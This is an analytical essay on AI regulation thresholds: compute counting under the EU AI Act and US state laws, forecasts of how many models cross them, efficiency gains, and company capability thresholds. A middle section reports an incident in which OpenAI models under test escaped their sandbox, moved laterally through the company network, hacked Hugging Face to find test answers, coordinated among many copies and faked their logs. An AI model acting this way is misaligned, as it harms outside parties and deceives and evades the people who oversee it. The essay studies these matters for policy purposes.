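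Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. This difference would not change the legal result for most models, but it could for one counted at 8.5 × 10^24 by design and 1.2 × 10^25 by hardware, because the two figures fall on opposite sides of the 10^25 threshold. They suggest requiring both figures and using their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which in this example is 1.01 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

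The Commission's guidelines let providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP has to keep monitoring the total but doesn't have to notify anyone, although the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. This gives developers near the threshold some of the same freedom that French employers have over their declared headcount. There are far too few models of that size to tell from the data whether any developer is using this freedom.

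### What counts as training

The larger uncertainty is which computation to count. For the 10^25 test, the Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but for the 10^23 test it counts only the computation that directly updates the parameters.

Erben and colleagues propose a more mechanical approach. They count an activity if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the current state of that model and would be of little use for training another. The two approaches mostly agree:

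| Activity | Commission, for the 10^25 test | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Private synthetic data | Count, including rejected samples | Leave out if reusable |
| Public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Leave out if the teacher is fixed |
| Abandoned experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Merged models | Add together | Add together, counting a shared base once |

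The state laws are much less detailed. They count compute from the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", but do not mention most of the activities in the table.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. The attempts often use far more computation than the adjustments. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, needed about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the adjustments would miss more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues count both, because the games were useful mainly to the version of the program that had played them. The state laws mention reinforcement learning but don't specify whether the attempts count.

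Even a complete count of training compute gives every operation equal weight. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, argues in an essay written with policy staff at Google DeepMind that this is increasingly misleading. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a benchmark of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was GPT-4o with extra reasoning training, which probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's original training. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering, but using the extra training compute for ordinary training instead would have made hardly any difference.

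This is a problem for another of Erben and colleagues' proposals, which would excuse developers from tracking activities in detail if those activities together use less than 20% of the total compute. The exemption is reasonable for counting compute, since an error of that size will seldom move a model across a threshold. But a regulator that relied on the simplified figures could miss the part of the training that did most to make the model dangerous. The proposal lets the regulator ask for the details, but the regulator would have to know that it needed them.

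Generating synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written, can also use a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about 25% of the budget for the main training run. If a developer generates 100 private samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It doesn't count compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from the rest of the internet. A developer could apparently lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic data for similar practical reasons, but they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation as something to count.

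The biggest gap in the count probably comes from the larger "teacher" models used in distillation. DistilBERT, an early "student" model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher and 8 × 10^24 to train a student. The student falls below both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, although much of its ability comes from a training run that exceeded both. Epoch AI objects to excluding the teacher's compute, and to the similar treatment of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

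There are reasonable arguments for leaving the teacher's compute out of the student's total. One teacher can train a dozen students, so adding all of its training compute to each would count the same run a dozen times, and nobody knows how to divide it fairly. A developer that pays to use another company's model as a teacher may not know how much compute that model took to train. New York's original bill named distilled models as a separate category, which seems a better solution than trying to apportion the compute. The state dropped that category when it adopted California's definition.

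Merging models can produce one that exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold even though none of the original models did. If a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then makes two specialised versions with another 3 × 10^24 each, each version totals 9 × 10^24. Averaging their parameters into a single model brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues accept this result but note that merging usually improves a model by less than the added compute suggests. When a developer instead builds a new model from several existing ones that run in turn, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest. Ten models of 10^25 would then count as 10^25, not 10^26, which they admit could be used to hide compute. The Commission's guidelines appear to require the full sum.

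The compute a developer uses to modify its own model later also counts. A model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations before release would become a frontier model in California after another 6 × 10^24 of fine-tuning. The treatment of changes by a different company is less clear. If that company lightly fine-tunes a public model that is already above 10^26, the result still meets the definition of a frontier model. But SB 53 seems to treat the company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. None of the three states has an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule.

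None of these laws counts inference, the computation a model uses when people run it, except where the EU's rules count the generation of training data. A model's legal status therefore doesn't depend on how much computation its users use for each question. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a developer can make up for less training by having the model reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Tools such as web search can also add abilities.

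### Who reports the figure and who can check it

In the EU, the provider has to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep monitoring its use of compute and notify the Commission if the total later reaches the threshold or looks likely to. Erben and colleagues think developers normally know whether they will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final run starts, because they have to reserve so many chips. The regulator therefore gets an early warning, but has no trained model to assess yet.

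California requires no such notification. A developer is covered once it starts training a model intending to use more than 10^26 operations, but it makes that judgement itself. It must publish a report giving details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. New York will require developers of frontier models to file disclosures, according to Davis Polk, so the state should at least learn which companies consider themselves covered. Illinois's audits will examine large frontier developers' risks and precautions, so a company that wrongly thinks it is below the threshold will probably never hire an auditor.

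Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers give providers a good reason to report honestly, but an inspector can't simply measure how much computation went into a finished model.

Erben and colleagues suggest several ways to check the compute a developer reports. A regulator could compare the design and hardware estimates, since a large gap between them may reveal an error, although both rely on information from the developer. It could ask cloud companies how much computing a customer used, but it is unclear whether the AI Act gives it the right to do so, and some developers own their data centres. It could also investigate models that perform suspiciously well for their reported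 compute, although it would be hard to tell whether the developer had lied or had found an excellent new training method.

Employees may be a better source for the true compute total. SB 53 gives special protection to employees who report violations, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who knows the total from scheduling the chips may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

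Unreported training runs are harder still to find. Regulators could keep a register of large computing clusters, which are difficult to hide, and calculate the maximum number of operations each could perform. In a year at 60% utilisation, the 16,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. But the owner might have used them to train one model above the American threshold, a dozen models between the two thresholds, or no model at all if the chips were used all year to answer customers' questions.

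## Which AI models the compute thresholds catch and miss

Very few models exceeded 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP when lawmakers chose those thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that by April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data to forecast how those counts will grow by the end of 2028. It also considers a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date.

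| Line | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 by end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| A tenth of the largest run | – | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 a year |

The forecast starts from the total computing power available for AI. Kumar and Manning used two estimates of its yearly growth, 3.4-fold from an analysis of chip supply and spending, and 6.3-fold from past training runs. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight as the higher one, which puts yearly growth at about 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for release in 2027 and 2028. They divided this amount among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

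In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of all training compute, or 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough to train about six models averaging 2 × 10^25 FLOP each. If total training compute and the largest training run grow at the same rate, the number of models near the top hardly changes, which is why the forecast for a threshold that moves with the largest run is steady. A fixed threshold does not rise with training compute, so more new models exceed it each year than the year before.

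Whether a fixed or a moving threshold works better depends on which models the law is meant to cover. The EU AI Act targets models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Since 165 models can't all do that, a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would catch many ordinary ones by 2028. But if legislators are worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, that ability is no less dangerous once 200 models have it, and a moving threshold would exempt most of them.

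A moving threshold also depends heavily on whichever company uses the most compute. If someone trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 10^26, and the rules no longer cover any model below that, even one that is better than the model trained with 10^27.

### Why the counts are shaky

Twenty months after the forecast, its estimate of the number of models above 10^26 looks more likely to be too high than too low. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, reported that outside analysts still put only a few models above that threshold. Total computing power had kept growing, but developers were not using it for ever larger training runs.

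OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest case. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, and researchers had meanwhile found ways to improve performance with less compute. Epoch AI's researchers saw this as a pause and expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, so Kumar and Manning may be wrong only about the timing.

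Epoch AI's database of notable models leaves out many lesser ones, so it undercounts models, especially those well below the frontier. Errors in the compute estimates for Claude models seem to inflate the count instead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high.

An overestimate like that makes it harder for outsiders to judge the threshold. Developers seldom publish their compute totals, so analysts have to estimate them and may be tempted to do so from how capable a model is. This method overestimates the compute of models that get a lot of capability from few operations. A compute threshold misses these models, but the analyst's estimates will place them above it.

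### What Anthropic's figures establish

Kaplan's article is the best evidence so far that compute thresholds miss models they are meant to catch, because it comes from a company that knows its own compute totals. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, and some of these advanced the frontier. A trigger meant for the most capable models therefore missed at least some of them, from one of the leading developers. The number of models below the threshold is weaker evidence, since companies also release small, cheap models that no legislator wanted under the stricter duties. The article doesn't give the share of the most capable models that the trigger missed, and OpenAI or Google may train differently.

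Anthropic used these figures to support a threshold ten times lower, which would bring more of its own models under the law. The figures are therefore hard to dismiss as a company's attempt to get lighter regulation.

Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, but also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true if developers use a great deal of compute to find the better algorithms. A company might run thousands of experiments, then use what it learned to train the final model with relatively little compute. The compute thresholds count the final run but mostly leave out the experiments, so they can miss a company whose advantage comes from having more chips than almost anyone else.

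California has probably lost little from these misses so far. A company that has trained even one model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer under SB 53, although it must publish a report on release only for models above that threshold. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its main models either way, but its reports on models below the threshold are voluntary, and a less careful company with equally good methods could publish nothing.

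California's legislators partly anticipated this. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. But Anthropic is not a small company, and these models were not behind the frontier. The legislators expected danger to spread from models above the 10^26 threshold to models below it, and seem not to have considered that frontier models themselves might fall below the threshold.

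### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known AI incident of 2026 also fell outside California's reporting rules, but for a different reason. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, disclosed that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions on its systems within hours. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated system while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, worked their way through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold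 the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

California's frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, an official there, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Snow was referring to the definition of a critical safety incident, not the 10^26 compute threshold.

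SB 53 defines a critical safety incident to include unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Even without an injury, the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

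Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the first three parts did not apply. The fourth comes closer to applying, since Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion for evaluations did not cover the deception. The state evidently disagreed, or did not think the deception showed enough extra risk of catastrophe. A spokesperson for the emergency services office said SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

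A report to the state is required only if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and the event fits the definition of an incident. According to the official explanation, the attack did not fit the definition, and that would have been true even if OpenAI had trained the models with 10^28 operations. The case is therefore strong evidence that the incident definition was too narrow, but not that the compute threshold was too high. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold, together with a cost test, but its definition of an incident was based on increased risk and did not require anyone to have been hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security,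 and later signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

After the attack, Newsom told state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It recommends requiring developers to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, as the podcaster Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. They would usually have two days to report. The present limit is 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The legislature has not yet acted on any of the recommendations.

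The new definition would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack, provided that the law covered the models involved. As long as SB 53 applies only above 10^26 operations, changing the meaning of "incident" won't help if a developer trains a model that is equally good at hacking with 5 × 10^25. It therefore matters whom the new rules would bind, and accounts differ. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) promises baseline standards "for all AI developers", while Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier company. If "frontier" keeps its present meaning, those are very different groups.

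The recommendations would also have companies report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, and would let the state cap that share. This would catch the experiments that the 10^26 test misses. But Wiblin warns that legislators will have to define AI research so that companies can't just relabel it. Westover and Sheffield had the same difficulty with "capabilities activities".

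California can already sue AI developers without relying on a threshold. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). In Kaplow's terms, the lawsuit replaces a rule with a standard. Such a suit can cover a model of any size, but only after the damage is done, and a court may take years to decide what OpenAI should have done.

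### The same capability for less compute

Even a well-placed compute threshold catches its intended models less reliably over time, because developers keep finding ways to do more with each operation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

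If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take

C / g^t

after t years. The time until it takes only a tenth as much is ln 10 / ln g years. For a capability that takes 10^26 operations today:

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | Falls to 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
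| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

The exact rate makes only a limited difference, because even the slowest row gives a lifetime of about two years, and legislation is slow. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, but the duty to have a safety framework starts in January 2028. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the governor signed the law will take about 7 × 10^24 when that duty begins, which is also below the EU's lower threshold.

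Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar or better ability, that December. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts their final training runs at 30.84 million and 2.788 million chip-hours respectively, and DeepSeek used weaker chips. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula (6 × active parameters × tokens) gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore catches Llama 3.1 405B but misses DeepSeek-V3, as would a threshold of 5 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25.

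Better methods also help companies that carry out very large training runs. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's most helpful innovations work best at large scale. When two developers use the same methods, the one with more compute usually gets the better model. Compute is therefore still a fair guide to which of this year's models are strongest, but it is a poor guide to how they compare with models from two years ago. A fixed statutory threshold depends on the second comparison because it applies the same number to models from different years.

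Some of the apparent reduction in compute may only be a shift from training to use, where a model makes up for less training by reasoning for longer. This hardly matters to a legislator worried about what a model can do, because training compute falls either way.

Progress may now be faster than sixfold. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted details of what was driving this, partly because they might help others speed up. The redaction is sensible, but it means legislatures have to set a compute threshold without knowing how quickly it will go out of date.

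Tying the threshold to the largest training run would not solve this and could make it worse. Kumar and Manning cite growth in model size of four to five times a year over the past decade. If the largest runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise about 20-fold in two years. If the compute needed for a fixed capability fell sixfold a year, it would fall 36-fold over the same period. A threshold that tracked the largest models and one that tracked a particular dangerous capability could therefore start at the same number and be more than 700 times apart two years later.

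### Gains after pretraining

Efficiency is harder to allow for because developers increasingly add other kinds of training to the one big run on text. A modest amount of reinforcement learning can improve a model more than a large increase in pretraining.

In Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, GPT-4.5, which is much larger than GPT-4o, scored 10 points higher than it on Anthropic's capability index. The reasoning model o1, which Epoch AI thinks is GPT-4o with some extra training, scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. In You's view, OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. A compute threshold between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would have caught GPT-4.5, the weaker of OpenAI's two improvements.

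Across the industry, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from about April 2024 as it had before. Growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, also sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing matches only loosely, since OpenAI did not release the first version of its reasoning model o1 until September 2024, and other things changed in the same period. Still, both trends are consistent with capability having become less closely tied to the size of the pretraining run.

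After training, developers can make a model still more capable by running it for longer or running many copies of it. At Hugging Face, around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. One copy of the same model working alone might have given up or taken weeks. The number of copies depends on how many chips the operator has free that day, so a count of training operations can't measure it.

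### Limiting loss instead of compute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting pretraining loss, which seems to address many of these problems. Suppose a new method lets a developer reach the same loss with a sixth of the compute, putting the model below a compute threshold. A limit on loss would still cover it. Nobody would need to argue about whether to count the compute used for rejected synthetic data or a teacher model, since the loss reflects whatever the developer did to reach it.

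It also keeps one of the main advantages of compute, which is that a company could tell in advance, with fair accuracy, whether a planned run would exceed the limit. Kaplan helped lead the 2020 research that found that loss falls predictably as compute grows, and developers have since used such curves to forecast the loss of a large run from several small ones.

But, as Kaplan objected, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so it ranks GPT-4.5 above the more capable o1. A compute threshold has the same flaw, so adding a loss limit to it would correct for the drift in pretraining efficiency but not for reinforcement learning, which seems to be the source of much of the recent growth. Pachocki proposed loss as one measure among several, and some of the others might account for reinforcement learning.

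Loss is also harder to use in practice, because a loss figure means little unless everybody measures it on the same text and no company has trained on that text. If the test text were mostly web pages, a developer could train more heavily on computer code and produce a model that is better at hacking but has a higher loss. Regulators would need to keep the test text secret and change it regularly. Counting operations avoids this problem because an operation is the same in every data centre.

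### Is compute still good enough as a first filter?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the main defence of compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can calculate it before training, and that outsiders can partly verify it. No other measure they considered did as well on all of these counts. They accepted that compute was an imperfect proxy, so they wanted it used only as a first filter. Exceeding the threshold would lead to a notification and an evaluation, whose results would help decide what precautions the developer had to take.

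Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds were likely to fail. In one of Hooker's examples, Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023, did worse on standard tests than Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training the Llama model took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. Hooker also pointed out how much developers can improve a model after training.

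Hooker's factual claims have mostly proved right. Falcon came out about seven months before the Llama model, while methods were improving fast, so a defender of compute thresholds could reasonably reply in 2024 that compute still ranked models released at about the same time fairly well. That reply is weaker now because compute ranks GPT-4.5 and o1 in the wrong order, though OpenAI released them within a few months of each other, and some frontier Claude models have needed fewer than 10^26 operations.

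If compute is only a first filter, it can catch too many models without much harm, because the evaluation that follows can release the harmless ones. But no later step can recover a dangerous model that the filter misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 dangerous models, the filter catches 60, and the evaluation recognises 90% of those, so regulators find 54. A perfect evaluation would raise this to 60, while a lower threshold that caught 90 of the dangerous models would raise it to 81 with the same evaluation. The low precision that Heim and Koessler concede therefore does little damage to their argument. The misses that Anthropic disclosed do much more, because they show that 10^26 is now too high for the first filter Heim and Koessler had in mind.

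The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is easier to defend. Anthropic asks for the same threshold, and it probably wouldn't if it expected its own best models to fall below it. But DeepSeek-V3 fell below it two years ago, and if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that needs 6 × 10^25 operations today will need only 10^25 by December 2027.

Heim and Koessler recommended using compute as a first filter, to pick out models for further evaluation. The American state laws don't really use it that way. In California, crossing 10^26 operations leads directly to duties to publish and report, and no state official evaluates the model to decide whether the law should cover it. The EU is closer to what they recommended, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can evaluate the model itself. Arguments for a first filter therefore support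 the EU law more than the three state laws, which set a higher threshold.

Hooker's remedies are less convincing than the diagnosis. One is to replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust to the models released each year. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would also raise the threshold as long as training runs are growing, even though the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability is falling. Hooker's other main suggestion, to combine compute with other measures of risk, avoids that problem. But most of those measures require a trained model, and the developer has to know before then whether to take precautions during training.

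On that narrower question, Heim and Koessler's case still holds up. Predicted loss is the only serious alternative to compute among the quantities that can be known before a training run begins, and it misses the same models. But the threshold now has to be lower. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that about 135 more models will cross 10^25 between April 2025 and the end of 2028, or roughly 37 a year, with more of them towards the end. A small office could read that many notifications, but evaluating each model properly would take a far bigger one.

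## How capability thresholds are tested and triggered

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, so a dangerous model can't escape it just because its developer trained it with less compute. But nobody can measure the dangerous ability directly. To find out for certain whether a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon, a tester would have to let amateurs try to make one. Developers instead test something safer and infer from the results whether the model has the dangerous ability, so capability thresholds rely on proxies, as compute thresholds do.

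Most experience with capability thresholds comes from AI companies' own policies. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company built its original policy of September 2023 on if-then commitments, under which it would add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model exceeded a certain level of ability.

### From a written definition to safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would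 otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

Anthropic defines the higher threshold in more detail. The "small number" might be hundreds, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date is useful because, if Anthropic compared each model only with the one before it, ten small improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any single model adding much. The lower threshold has no such baseline, and Anthropic doesn't specify how much help is "significant". It's therefore unclear whether a model that raised an amateur's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 would count.

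The next step is to choose tests that approximate a real attack. Testers can ask a model exam questions about virology, have it find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, or ask volunteers to plan an attack on paper with and without its help. Each test covers only part of what an attacker would have to do, and a model that excels at one part could still be useless at the rest.

Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, which the field calls elicitation, because a determined user will look for it too. They switch off refusals, supply tools and allow repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

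1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Getting ten answers helps a user only if they can tell which one is right, which experts often can and amateurs often can't. According to the policy's revision history (Anthropic, 2026), a review in October 2024 found that some of Anthropic's evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have made it badly underestimate its models. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

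A careful developer leaves a safety margin because a model can improve between rounds of tests. Anthropic's original policy aimed for tests that would give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) to reach the dangerous ability. A review found that Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

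Someone then has to decide whether the evidence shows that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic now acknowledges that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will settle this, and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. In Kaplow's terms, this makes the threshold more of a standard than a rule. Reasonable experts can interpret the same words and evidence differently, as they can with the 2026 biosecurity policy.

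Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when a model reaches the lower threshold. These include classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and better security for the model's weights. Beyond the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats.

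### Who decides, and what the decision changes

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. The table compares the latest Anthropic version with the versions the other two companies published in 2025:

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower weapons threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Meaningful help for novices in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
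| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows | ASL-3 protections | Adequate safeguards before release | Stronger security, and an approved safety case before general release |

In all three, the company bound by the trigger also decides whether its model has met it. This is a conflict of interest, because deciding that it has can delay a product. But the company also knows far more about the model than anyone else, so an outsider would have to decide with less information.

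The policies differ in how easily someone else can overrule that decision. OpenAI's board can reverse the leadership's decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that elects some of the directors) about the decision. It needs approval from the board and the trust only if it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

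Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months and shows the full text to at least 200 employees. It must have the report reviewed externally if both a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the published version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trust can request a review at other times, but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

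Crossing a threshold may also change less than it once would have. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For new biological weapons, the industry recommendation, which Anthropic doesn't commit to following on its own, would probably mean security close to SL4. The research institute RAND, which defined that level, meant it to keep out most state hackers.

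Its reason is that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but such provisions make these triggers weaker than they look, because a developer may still be able to release a model that has "crossed the threshold" before it is safe.

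### Triggering without proof

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used them. For every earlier model, Anthropic had clearly ruled out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

The evidence in Opus 4's system card (the safety document released with a model) included a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people with only the internet averaged 25%, and plans by people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. Jared Kaplan said of making something like COVID that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Neither the trial nor the modelling shows that an amateur could make a biological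 weapon.

It can still be right to apply safeguards on such evidence. Let p be the probability that the model is really over the threshold, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false catch. Applying the safeguards has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (F + M).

If missing a dangerous model is five times as bad as restricting a safe one, the safeguards are worthwhile once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 17%. If it is 100 times as bad, 1% is enough. Waiting for proof would make sense only if missing a dangerous model did no more harm than inconveniencing some biologists with unnecessary safeguards. "We can't rule it out" is also an incomplete trigger because it doesn't specify a probability, so one company might consider a danger ruled out at 5% and another at 0.1%.

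In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on the web, as having high biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic's decision also drew criticism from Obsolete, which pointed out that in 2023 the company had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but these did not include the detailed warning tests it had originally promised.

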